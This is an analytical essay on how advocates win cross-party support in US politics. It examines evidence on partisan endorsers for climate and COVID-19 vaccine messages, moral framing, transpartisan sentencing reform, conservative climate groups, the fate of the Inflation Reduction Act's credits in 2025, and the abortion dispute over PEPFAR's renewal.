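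In *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021), Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute reanalysed the data to see who had changed their minds. They reproduced the 7-point gain among Republicans, then trained a model to predict each person's response from 11 characteristics, such as age and ethnicity. Belief in global warming was 45 points lower in the advertising areas among the tenth of the sample with the worst predicted response, and 64 points higher among the tenth with the best.

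Those figures are probably far too large. The researchers resampled their data before splitting it into training and test sets, so many people appeared in both, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Their simpler regression is more believable. It shows almost no effect on white respondents as a group and a gain of 23 points among people aged 18 to 24. Belief was 6 to 8 points lower among people aged 45 to 64, but that could be chance. The campaign seems to have worked best on young and non-white people, who make up a small part of the Republican primary electorate.

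### Republican leaders and the COVID-19 vaccines

Several teams tested whether Republican endorsements could make people more willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement by Republican leaders, an endorsement by Democratic leaders, or a neutral message. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, compared a video of Donald Trump with one of a public health expert. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, reported ten experiments on 85,191 people between 2020 and 2022. Two tested endorsements, including one by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist.

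| Study | Who took part | Endorser | Stated intention to get vaccinated, compared with a control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink and colleagues | 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans, 2021 | Republican leaders | 5.7% higher |
| Robertson and colleagues | 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, 2021 | Trump | 85% more likely to answer yes rather than no |
| Baxter-King and colleagues | 14,946 adults, October 2020 | Trump | 9 points lower |
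| | | Fauci | 5.5 points higher |
| | 7,249 unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | Joe Biden | 10 points lower |
| | | Barack Obama | 11 points lower |

The results differ partly because the studies tested the endorsements on different people. Pink's and Robertson's teams recruited only Republicans or Trump voters. Baxter-King's October 2020 sample was not limited by party, and Trump's name raised vaccination intentions among strong Republicans but lowered them by more among Democrats. Fauci's endorsement helped about equally in both parties, and naming both men cancelled out the harm that Trump's name did alone.

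None of the eight endorsements that Baxter-King and colleagues tested in spring 2021 raised intentions, including Trump's, which is harder to reconcile with Pink's results. But each group had only about 800 people, and not all were Republicans, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Pink found. Each endorsement was also a single sentence in a survey question, which gives people less information than a video of the endorser speaking.

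All of these experiments relied on what people said they would do. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, counted actual vaccinations. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video in randomly chosen counties where fewer than half of residents had been vaccinated. In the video, a local news presenter reported that Trump was urging all Americans to get the vaccine, followed by a few seconds of a Fox News interview in which he recommended it. They chose Trump because, in their own polling that summer, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor.

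The researchers estimated that the campaign added an average of 103 first doses per county, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, at a cost of roughly one dollar per dose. But if the advertisements had done nothing, chance would have produced an increase this large about one time in ten. A test that also allowed for a harmful effect would raise that probability to about one in five. The result was even weaker when the researchers gave larger counties more weight.

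The extra vaccinations built up until about two weeks after the campaign, and then the gap between the two sets of counties began to narrow. This may be noise, or the video may have persuaded some people to get vaccinated sooner than they otherwise would have. Earlier vaccination would still have been useful in the autumn of 2021, when the virus was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. The effect was concentrated in counties where Trump had won less than about 69% of the vote. There was little sign of an effect in his strongest counties, where neighbours' hostility to the vaccine may have outweighed the video.

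Larsen and colleagues admit they cannot tell whether Trump made the difference or whether any good advertisement would have worked. An endorser from the other side can also put off some of the advocates' own allies. The researchers struggled to expand the campaign because the social media and drug companies they approached were wary of using Trump.

Plain information may be safer when a message will reach everybody. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues told some people that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a particular mask rule, and support for the rule rose by 6 points in both parties. In 2022, a warning about a winter surge and a reminder of what boosters do raised vaccinated people's intention to get a booster by about 8 points, regardless of party. Some of the other information they tested had no effect, but none of it widened the gap between the parties.

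### Arguments in the audience's own moral terms

Advocates can also keep the speaker and change the argument. The idea comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that liberals judge right and wrong mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that newspaper opinion pieces and public-service advertisements about the environment mostly appealed to care. They then wrote a message about purity that described pollution as disgusting. Among people who read it, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

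Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity, checked that readers recognised the moral value in each, and tested them on 705 American adults. None of the messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message did. Feinberg and Willer had compared purity with an appeal to care, so their result may partly reflect conservatives responding poorly to the care message.

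Wolsko and colleagues reported in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016) that patriotic language narrowed the political divide on climate and conservation. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer repeated that work in two studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (2026) and found that patriotic language did not narrow the divide.

The largest test so far covers more than moral framing. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by between 1 and 4 points, and the effects differed little between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. Climate Advocacy Lab, which helps campaigners use research, draws a similar lesson from a combined analysis of dozens of American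 experiments, which found that persuasion worked but had small effects.

The disappointing results may be partly because campaigners misjudge what conservatives value. In three experiments with 3,455 participants, reported in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first among their values. Messages that matched a person's top value helped modestly, but mismatched messages backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaign that sends every Republican an argument about purity will therefore often send a mismatched message.

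Moral arguments may also make a later compromise harder. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports that moral and non-moral arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms both persuaded American participants. But the moral arguments made participants see the subject more as a question of right and wrong, which can reduce willingness to compromise, while the non-moral ones made them see it less that way. Advocates who expect to bargain over a bill therefore have some reason to prefer arguments about cost or practicality.

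### Sentencing reform and coalitions from the edges

A transpartisan coalition is an alliance of politically distant groups that back the same measure for different reasons. *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?* (Hurlburt and Polimedio, 2016) draws lessons from four attempts to build one, which the think tank New America studied. A traditional bipartisan deal starts with experts and moderates, who present it as a compromise. In a transpartisan coalition, committed conservatives and progressives each make their own case for the measure, and trusted figures on each side vouch for it. Moderates join later. A conservative legislator can then vote for the bill as a conservative policy, which makes it harder for a primary opponent to call the vote a surrender.

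The most successful case was the campaign to send fewer people to prison, whose history David Dagan and Steven Teles wrote for New America. It began in Texas, where officials in 2007 expected to need about 17,000 more prison places within five years, at a cost of roughly $2 billion. Jerry Madden, a Republican legislator, and John Whitmire, a Democrat, persuaded the legislature to spend about $240 million on drug treatment and alternatives to prison instead. Conservatives could support this because prisons were expensive and gave the state great power over individuals, and progressives could support it because they thought the sentences were unjust.

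The partners then took the model to other states. By 2016, the Pew Charitable Trusts, one of the main funders, credited these efforts with sentencing reforms in 31 states. In December 2018 Congress passed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences and let more prisoners earn early release. The Senate approved it 87 to 12, and Trump signed it.

The gap between Republican and Democratic support for easing drug sentences widened as the laws passed. Hurlburt and Polimedio cite Pew polls in which Republican support rose from 41% in 2001 to 48% in 2014, while Democratic support rose from 48% to 66%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 18. The reformers needed Republican legislators to feel safe voting yes, and they could achieve that without persuading most Republican voters.

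Circumstances helped a great deal. Crime had fallen for years, so the issue mattered little to voters and neither party needed it to win elections. The Republicans who controlled Texas had little to gain from accusing Democrats of being soft on crime. Companies and unions with an interest in prisons proved weak opponents. Several large foundations also quietly funded the work for years, which gave conservatives time to change minds within their own movement before national politicians noticed.

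After murders rose sharply in 2020, some Republican support for criminal justice reform disappeared. Ron DeSantis promised to repeal the First Step Act while seeking the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, and a year later Louisiana's Republican legislature reversed much of the state's 2017 reform. A transpartisan law can survive a change of government and still be vulnerable when voters start to care about the issue again.

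Another coalition that New America studied was much shorter-lived. In 2011 progressives and Tea Party Republicans began working together to hold down the defence budget. At a private retreat they agreed to campaign only on the total budget, not on which weapons to cut or how to use the savings, which kept their other disagreements out of the alliance. They claim some credit for four years of falling budgets. After 2014, Islamic State's advance and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made security a leading issue, and both parties' leaders restored much of the money.

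### Why the evangelical climate alliance failed

Between 2005 and 2009, environmental foundations quietly supported a small group of evangelical Christians who were teaching young churchgoers to care about the climate. As the 2009 cap-and-trade bill advanced in Congress, the funders pressed the group to make public statements that might sway conservative senators. Energy companies complained to other evangelical leaders, who told the group to keep quiet. The group had not had time to build support in the congregations, so the leaders faced no consequences for silencing it.

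Hurlburt and Polimedio conclude that the environmental groups misunderstood both how evangelicals organise and how much the conservative coalition depended on oil and gas producers. Evangelicals had little say in strategy, and Lydia Bean, who studied the alliance with Teles, said they "weren't even at the kids' table". The prison reformers had no opponent as strong as the oil industry, and they had spent years in Texas learning to trust each other.

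Climate advocates did better in Georgia, where they asked for something narrower. In 2013 Debbie Dooley, a founder of the Atlanta Tea Party, joined the Sierra Club in demanding that the state's monopoly electricity company buy more solar power. Dooley argued for customers' freedom to choose, not for lower emissions. The state's utility regulators, all Republicans, voted 3 to 2 to require the purchases.

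### The conservative climate groups

Inglis founded republicEn, originally the Energy and Enterprise Initiative, at George Mason University in 2012. It uses mainly talks and advertising to try to persuade conservatives to support a carbon tax whose revenue would pay for cuts in other taxes. No Republican-led Congress has come close to passing such a tax.

Citizens' Climate Lobby has tried to win votes more directly. Founded in 2007, it trains volunteers in hundreds of local chapters to meet with their representatives from either party. It wants a fee on carbon, with the revenue returned to households in equal payments. It helped establish the Climate Solutions Caucus in 2016, which Democrats could join only if a Republican joined with them. By mid-2018 the caucus had more than 40 Republican members. That July, only six House Republicans voted against a resolution that described a carbon tax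 as harmful to the economy.

In November 2018 two Republicans, Francis Rooney and Brian Fitzpatrick, were among the first sponsors of a bill based on Citizens' Climate Lobby's plan. Rooney was the only Republican to sponsor the next version, in 2019. The 2021 version had more than 90 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. The group had more success with the Growing Climate Solutions Act, a modest measure to help farmers and foresters get paid for storing carbon. The Senate passed it 92 to 8 in 2021, and it became law the next year.

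The Climate Leadership Council sought support from senior Republicans and businesses. In 2017 James Baker and George Shultz, who had both urged Republicans to approve New START, helped launch its plan for a carbon tax of $40 a ton, with payments to households and fewer regulations. ExxonMobil, BP and Shell became members. In 2021 an activist posing as a recruiter secretly filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that the company supported a carbon tax partly because it did not expect Congress to pass one. The council suspended ExxonMobil, and Congress never voted on the plan. Legislators can learn little from a powerful company's support for a policy if the company gives up nothing by offering it.

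The Conservative Climate Caucus is the largest of these efforts within Congress. John Curtis, then a Utah congressman, started it in 2021, and it grew to about 80 House Republicans. It promotes nuclear power, new technology and a continuing role for fossil fuels, and it does not ask members to support a carbon tax. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, and in 2025 all but two House Republicans voted for a law that ended many of its clean-energy tax credits early. Caucus members want some kind of climate policy, but membership has been a poor guide to their votes on the main bills.

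### Opinion, votes and the fate of Bob Inglis

Critics of the messenger strategy argue that changes in public opinion rarely change legislators' votes, and this record mostly supports them. Even if every Republican had responded like those in Goldberg's study, 60% would still not have said that global warming was happening, and very few would have voted on it. In an April 2021 Pew survey cited by The Journalist's Resource, 10% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters called climate change a top concern, compared with 49% on the Democratic side. Goldberg and his colleagues wrote that changing people's beliefs does not always change their behaviour or the policies they support. Persuading the public can still make a legislator's vote less risky, but somebody else has to ask the legislator for it.

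The fear that conservative partners will be punished usually rests on Bob Inglis's defeat. In 2009 he introduced a carbon tax bill that would have cut payroll taxes by the same amount. The next year he lost the Republican nomination to Trey Gowdy by 71% to 29%. Climate was clearly part of the reason, but Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank rescue, opposed sending more troops to Iraq in 2007, and voted to rebuke a fellow South Carolina Republican for shouting "You lie!" at Obama. Jeff Flake of Arizona co-sponsored the same carbon tax and still won a Republican nomination for the Senate in 2012.

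The eight Republicans who voted for the 2009 cap-and-trade bill are a better test, and defeat was less common among them than Inglis's story suggests. One left Congress that year to become secretary of the army. The other seven ran for the House or the Senate in 2010, and six won their party's nomination. The seventh, Mike Castle of Delaware, lost a Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate.

But fear of defeat can change votes even when few members lose their seats. Mark Kirk of Illinois, one of the six, promised during his Senate campaign to oppose cap and trade if elected. Republicans in competitive districts also risked losing to Democrats. Carlos Curbelo of Florida, who helped found the Climate Solutions Caucus, proposed a carbon tax in July 2018 and lost his seat to a Democrat that November. Climate groups had praised his work, but few of the Democratic voters he needed put his position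 on climate ahead of which party controlled the House. Advocates can lose partners in such districts even when the partnership is going well.

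## Passing a law with one party and giving the other a reason to keep it

The conservative climate groups never produced enough Republican votes for a national price on carbon. In August 2022 Democrats stopped waiting and passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without any Republican votes. The law paid companies and households to reduce emissions, rather than charging for emissions as a carbon tax would have. Its supporters expected much of the money to go to Republican areas, giving representatives there a reason to keep the law.

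Democrats could pass the law alone because the Senate handles some budget bills through reconciliation, which needs a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. Reconciliation bills have to deal with taxes and spending, which suited a law built around tax credits, amounts that companies and households subtract from their tax bills. But the next majority can use the same procedure, as Republicans did in July 2025 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Vice President JD Vance broke another 50–50 tie.

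### How a law can create its own defenders

Policy feedback happens when a law changes the politics around it, often by creating groups that benefit from the law and will defend it. The classic American example is Social Security, the federal pension. Politicians of both parties are afraid to cut it because it pays tens of millions of people every month, those people know where the money comes from, and organisations for older people watch for any threat to it.

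Democrats also had a more recent precedent in the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Congress passed it without Republican votes in 2010, and Republicans promised for seven years to repeal it. When they controlled both Congress and the presidency in 2017, millions of people would have lost insurance under repeal, and the last attempt failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51.

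Benefits create defenders for a policy only under certain conditions. People have to notice the benefit and connect it with the policy. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) call these two conditions visibility and traceability in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*. The benefit also has to arrive before the other party takes power, and it has to matter enough to particular people or places that they will fight for it. Those people need an organisation, such as a union or trade association, that can pressure legislators.

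### Where the money went and who noticed

Most of the money went to Republican areas. From the third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2024, companies invested $289 billion in clean energy projects and factories, according to the Clean Investment Monitor, a database run by the research firm Rhodium Group and MIT. Districts that Republicans represented in 2025 received $223 billion of it, or 77%. Announced jobs were spread more evenly. *More Than 400,000 New Clean Energy Jobs Have Been Created*, a count by the campaign group Climate Power, places 216,322 of them in Republican districts, a little over half and about the same as the Republican share of House seats.

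Gazmararian and colleagues surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 to test whether people noticed new clean energy projects near their homes. Within the same state, people living nearest to a project were about 6 points more likely than those farthest away to say they had seen one, but they were no more likely to credit the Biden administration. The surveys rule out an effect on credit larger than about 7 points, but not a smaller one. Nationally, 41% of people thought Joe Biden was responsible for new projects, 8 points fewer than credited their governor.

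One reason is that voters rarely heard the federal government mentioned. The researchers collected public statements about 327 factory projects and found that governors spoke about them more often than the White House did. Republican governors commented on 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies mostly thanked governors and local officials. Biden mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which had Republican support, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act, perhaps because he feared that his name would turn Republicans against the projects. Democrats risked making a factory seem partisan by claiming credit for it, but staying quiet left voters with no reason to defend the law.

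The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* describes interviews by the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, who looked for organised defenders in two counties where Ford was building battery plants. Hardin County, Kentucky, expected 5,000 jobs, and Calhoun County, Michigan, expected 1,700. Local leaders were enthusiastic about the jobs but thought the plants would go ahead whatever happened to federal incentives. When the researchers asked about a possible rollback, they heard that the money for "this project" was already in place. Construction union leaders saw the connection with federal policy, but one had trouble convincing his members that Donald Trump would undo policies that benefited them.

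Many of the future factory workers had not yet moved to the area and could not campaign for the plants, while the people who disliked the plants already lived there. In August 2024, three challengers in Marshall Township, next to the Michigan site, won by wide margins against officials who had supported the plant. Voters in Hardin County had no similar way to oppose their plant, because the state had bought the land decades earlier and local officials had little say over the project.

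Bergquist and Shepherd found that Harris made no gains in the 2024 presidential election in counties that had received clean energy factories. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties with and without investment across presidential, congressional and gubernatorial races, and found no consistent reward or punishment. The best evidence for policy feedback comes from opinion surveys. The law paid a bonus for projects in places that had depended on fossil fuels. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) found that support for renewable energy policies rose in those places from 2023, including among Republicans. People can evidently come to like wind and solar power without voting for the party that subsidised it.

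### The letters and the votes

Legislators, unlike most voters, know which companies are investing in their districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, opposing a full repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's credits. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, identified 32 House Republicans who might resist full repeal, partly by looking at how much money their districts had received. By March 2025, 21 House Republicans had signed a letter defending the credits, up from 18. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who organised it, warned Republican leaders not to assume they could repeal the credits and keep the signers' support (E&E News, *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits*). The Republican majority was so small that a handful of the 21 could have blocked any bill that Democrats opposed.

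The House passed its version in May by 215 votes to 214, with severe cuts to the credits. Ted Nordhaus, who founded the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power and new technology over limits on emissions, has argued that this vote disproved the Democrats' theory. In *After the Green Vortex*, he counts all 14 of the 2024 signers still in Congress as voting for the bill, but Garbarino missed the vote. A "no" from any of the others would still have defeated the bill.

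Two weeks later, 13 of these Republicans, including Garbarino, asked the Senate to soften the cuts. House Republicans (2025) wrote that they were proud to have prevented a full repeal but worried about ending several credits abruptly. They wanted eligibility to depend on when a project started construction, because permit delays make completion dates hard to predict. The Senate partly agreed. When the bill returned to the House in July, only one of the 13, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, voted against it, mainly citing its changes to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

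The signers never had a separate vote on the credits. The same bill extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts, which would otherwise have expired, and several signers cared more about other demands. Garbarino and two other New Yorkers wanted a larger deduction for state and local taxes, and the law raised the limit from $10,000 to $40,000. In the 2017 health care vote, by contrast, a Republican who wanted to save people's insurance could vote no without also raising taxes.

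### What the 2025 law cut and kept

The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* by Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues (2025). The savings are official estimates through 2033 for electricity, carbon capture and factories, and through 2034 for the rest. A minus sign means the change costs the government money.

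| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Federal saving ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| New wind and solar plants | Projects must start by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 | 152, including the row below |
| New nuclear, geothermal and energy storage | Full credit for projects that start by the end of 2033, then a phase-out | See above |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with limits on foreign ownership | 0 |
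| Carbon capture | Kept, with higher payments for reusing the carbon | −11 |
| Clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029 | −26 |
| Factories making clean energy parts | Mostly kept, but wind parts lose the credit sooner | 49 |
| Electric vehicles | Ended on 30 September 2025 | 190 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended on 31 December 2025 | 99 |

The law also cancelled most of the unspent grants and loans. It kept the older credits for wind and solar projects begun before 2025, which would cost the government over $100 billion between 2026 and 2033. This was a shrewd way to divide the credits' defenders, because only projects that did not yet exist lost out. The companies with the most money already at stake could finish their projects and, as the people in Michigan and Kentucky had told Bergquist and Shepherd, had what they needed.

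### Why those credits survived

If local investment had protected the credits, the wind and solar credits should have fared better than the nuclear ones, since companies were building many wind and solar projects and almost no new reactors. Solar farms with batteries are an even clearer test, because the panels and batteries share a site and often an owner, yet the batteries can get the full credit until 2033 while the panels face the early deadline.

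Local interests did help somewhat. The factory credit kept about half of its expected spending, and many of the factories were in Republican districts. Senators Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa, which gets more than half of its electricity from wind, joined Lisa Murkowski of Alaska in proposing easier terms for wind and solar. The final law gave developers a year to start construction, up from 60 days in the House bill. The Senate also dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects after several moderate senators objected, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten its definition of starting construction, which reversed some of these gains.

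Lobbying better explains why some credits became more generous. Oil companies use captured carbon dioxide to push more oil out of old wells, and the 2025 law raised the payment for this use by roughly 40%. Farm states gained from the fuel credit. The oil and farm industries had close ties to Republicans long before 2022, whereas wind and solar companies lobbied hard but had fewer allies in the party.

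Republicans probably chose which credits to go after first based on which technologies were associated with Democrats, namely wind, solar and electric cars. They titled the relevant chapter of the law "Ending Green New Deal Spending, Promoting America-First Energy", a reference to a Democratic climate plan. Even within the factory credit, wind parts fared worse than batteries.

Republicans also had a financial reason to cut many of the same credits. They needed money to pay for tax cuts, and the electric vehicle credits alone were worth $190 billion. Heavy use by companies raised the cost of the credits, which made them more tempting to cut. When the law passed, the factory credit was expected to cost $37 billion over ten years, but by May 2023 the official estimate of the savings from repealing it was $101 billion for 2026 to 2033 alone. Republicans could also reasonably argue that wind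 and solar power no longer needed subsidies. But neither argument explains why they made the carbon capture credit more expensive for the government, or why senators wanted a new tax on wind and solar.

The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of a product's association with a party, because the industries Republicans trusted were mostly the ones whose products did not look Democratic. Both explanations fit the overall pattern better than local money does.

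### The new Congress

Democrats won the House and Senate in November 2026 and will take control in January. They can hold hearings on the cancelled grants and bargain over spending, but McDermott (2026) points out in *Democrats plan to push clean energy to lower bills* that they lack the votes to override Trump's vetoes. Trump has predicted that the two sides will start making deals "after a couple of months of vetoes". They have little time, because wind and solar projects that had not started by July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to get the credit.

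Most of the Republicans targeted by a solar industry campaign fund lost their seats, according to Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy's enemies in Congress*. The fund may not have caused those losses, since campaign funds usually pick vulnerable opponents and Republicans did badly in that election generally. McDermott also notes that climate change was not a central issue. Democrats now present clean energy mainly as a way to lower electricity bills.

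### Was it better than waiting?

In July 2026, Lily Bermel of MIT published *Glass Half Full*, an optimistic estimate of what remains. It uses a model of the power sector to compare current policy with a future in which the 2022 law and Biden's power plant regulations had stayed in place. In the model, current policy delivers on average 74% of the new clean capacity and 67% of the cut in emissions from 2025 to 2035.

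These figures count everything since 2021, including plants that companies would have built without federal help, so they do not show that two-thirds of the law's effect survived. Bermel says the remaining credits barely change the amount of clean capacity in the model. Those credits mostly support technologies, such as new reactors, that do not become competitive in the model before 2035. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have since signed deals to support more than 20 gigawatts of nuclear power, so the credits may matter more than the model suggests.

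The model also leaves out much of what the Trump administration has done without Congress. By June 2026 the Pentagon was holding up permits for about 29 gigawatts of wind power, according to the industry's count. Factory investment fell to $8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, its lowest in three years. In December 2025 Ford said it would move both of its battery plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many workers in Kentucky. Congress had kept the credit for making batteries but ended the credits for buying electric cars.

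Nordhaus thinks Democrats should have sought Republican partners. He notes that two other laws from Biden's term, on infrastructure and semiconductor factories, passed with Republican votes and survived 2025 largely intact. The budget law raised the main semiconductor credit from 25% to 35%. But the semiconductor law is not a fair test of his argument, because semiconductors had never been tied to one party and appealed to Republicans worried about China. Trump's first-day order paused some of the infrastructure law's spending too, so Republican votes didn't fully protect it.

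Bermel makes a stronger case that passing the law with one party's votes did harm. Before 2022, Congress had repeatedly extended the wind and solar credits with votes from both parties. Afterwards, many Republican leaders turned against both clean energy and the power lines that would carry it, which made negotiations over faster permits harder in 2024. An ordinary extension of the old credits might have been smaller but lasted longer. Nobody can know, because Trump disliked wind power long before the law passed and might have ended those credits anyway.

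Democrats were probably right not to wait. No Republican was offering to vote for a climate programme of this size, and the credit for new wind farms had already lapsed at the end of 2021. The 2022 law helped pay for projects that will run for decades, and a developer who started in time can still collect credits for ten years after the plant opens. Kupzok (2025), in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, goes further, arguing that the strategy remains the most promising way to build a lasting coalition because it gives companies that could decarbonise a stake in climate policy. Events in 2025 suggest that these companies will defend their own projects much more reliably than the law itself.

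Bermel advises against simply restoring the wind and solar credits. If Democrats restored them alone, the credits would be an obvious target for the next Republican majority. In the model, losing the credits delays solar and batteries by only about two and a half years, and some solar developers have said they do not want them back. Bermel would rather Congress speed up permits for power lines and all kinds of energy projects. That would need Republican votes, and oil and gas companies also want it.

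## Keeping the request narrow: the American AIDS programme PEPFAR

Since 2003, supporters of the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR, have asked Congress to pay for treating and preventing HIV abroad, chiefly in Africa, and have mostly tried to keep other disputes out of the request. Democrats took the opposite approach to climate in 2022, when they put nearly everything they wanted into one law. PEPFAR has spent more than $120 billion in over 50 countries and, by its own widely accepted count, has saved 26 million lives. Both parties supported it for twenty years, but in 2023 anti-abortion groups turned its renewal into a test of legislators' views on abortion.

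### The coalition of 2003

In the early 2000s AIDS was killing about 3 million people a year, and very few Africans could get the drugs that kept patients alive in rich countries. AIDS activists, most of them on the left, were campaigning for cheap generic versions. Evangelical Christians knew the disease through their mission hospitals. In 2002 the evangelist Franklin Graham held a conference on AIDS in Washington. Jesse Helms, who had led the Senate's opposition to the INF Treaty, said there that he was ashamed of having done so little about the disease. In January 2003 George W. Bush, whose aides had been quietly planning a treatment programme, asked Congress for $15 billion over five years.

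The partners disagreed about prevention. Many Republicans wanted to promote abstinence, while Democrats and activists favoured condoms. The 2003 law funded both approaches. From 2006 it reserved a third of prevention funds for promoting abstinence until marriage and at least 55% of all funds for treatment. It also let religious groups take part without handing out condoms.

Bush exempted PEPFAR from the Mexico City policy, which Republican presidents since Reagan have applied to family planning aid and Democratic presidents have withdrawn. The policy requires foreign organisations that take the aid to promise not to perform or promote abortion with money from any source. Because of the exemption, an African clinic could get AIDS funds whatever its position on abortion, and neither party had to compromise on the issue to vote for the programme.

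Under the compromise on prevention, PEPFAR had spent more than $1.4 billion on promoting abstinence and faithfulness by 2013. In a 2016 *Health Affairs* paper, researchers compared 22 African countries and found no effect from this spending on sexual behaviour.

Negotiators used the same approach in 2008. Bush wanted to double the budget to $30 billion and keep what he called "the principles that have changed behavior", according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Keeping PEPFAR International AIDS Relief on Target*. A Democratic draft would have linked AIDS services with family planning. The final bill left out that link, and in return Republicans accepted a weaker rule on abstinence, which required officials to give Congress an explanation if spending on it fell too low.

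The periods and sums below come from KFF's *An Update on PEPFAR Reauthorization*. The 2008 sum also covered tuberculosis and malaria.

| Year | Budget years covered | Sum authorised | How Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2004–2008 | $15 billion | House 375–41, Senate by voice vote |
| 2008 | 2009–2013 | $48 billion | House 303–115, Senate 80–16 |
| 2013 | 2014–2018 | None stated | No recorded vote |
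| 2018 | 2019–2023 | None stated | No recorded vote |
| 2024 | To 25 March 2025 | None stated | Inside a large spending law |

By 2013, renewing PEPFAR was close to automatic. Johnson's *What the rescissions package passed by Congress means for PEPFAR*, written for the George W. Bush Institute, describes members of Congress and staff from both parties visiting the clinics.

### How abortion entered the debate

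The next renewal was due by 30 September 2023. Missing the deadline would end only a few provisions, not PEPFAR itself, because most of the 2003 law has no end date and Congress funds the programme separately each year. Renewal was mainly a way for Congress to restate its support, but it also gave anyone who wanted to change the programme a bill to amend.

Anti-abortion groups had new ambitions after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022. That September, PEPFAR's officials published a strategy that signalled support for "sexual and reproductive health and rights", a common phrase in global health that can include abortion.

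On 1 May 2023 the Heritage Foundation published *Reassessing America's $30 Billion Global AIDS Relief Program* (Meisburger, 2023), which opposed a simple renewal. Meisburger argued that the phrase was code for abortion and that the Biden administration was using AIDS money to promote its social agenda overseas. The evidence was mostly indirect. Two of PEPFAR's largest partners had publicly defended abortion rights after *Roe* was overturned, and Democrats received 93% of the campaign donations from State Department staff and 99.8% of those from staff of three large non-profit partners. Meisburger wanted Congress to apply the Mexico City policy to PEPFAR by law and to withhold further funding until it did.

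The donation figures cover only people who gave to campaigns, 302 of them at the three non-profits, and are not evidence of how clinics spent their grants. But they did expose a weakness in PEPFAR's position, because few of the people running it were visibly Republican even though a Republican president had founded it.

Since 1973, American law has banned spending foreign aid on abortion as a method of family planning. KFF's *PEPFAR Reauthorization* (2023) reported in September that nobody had produced evidence of PEPFAR supporting any prohibited abortion activity. John Nkengasong, who ran the programme, denied that it offered a platform for abortion in Africa. His office reminded every partner of the rules and revised the strategy document to state that PEPFAR did not fund abortions.

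In January 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told Congress that four PEPFAR-funded nurses in Mozambique had performed 21 abortions since 2021. The Heritage Foundation's *PEPFAR* (2025) cites the case as proof that the programme broke the law. The critics were right that official checks could miss a breach. But the existing ban already covered these abortions, and 21 in four years do not amount to a policy of promoting abortion in a programme that supplies medicine to about 20 million people.

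### Why supporters could not pass a simple renewal

Anti-abortion organisations rate members of Congress on their votes. According to Think Global Health, a Council on Foreign Relations website, these groups warned that they would lower the rating of any Republican who voted for a "clean" renewal, one without new conditions on abortion. Republicans who had long supported PEPFAR now had to choose between a programme few constituents knew about and a rating primary voters might see.

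Democrats could not accept the groups' condition either, because writing the Mexico City policy into PEPFAR's law would have stopped future Democratic presidents from withdrawing it. Most members of both parties still wanted to pay for AIDS treatment, but voting for either version of the bill now meant taking a side on abortion.

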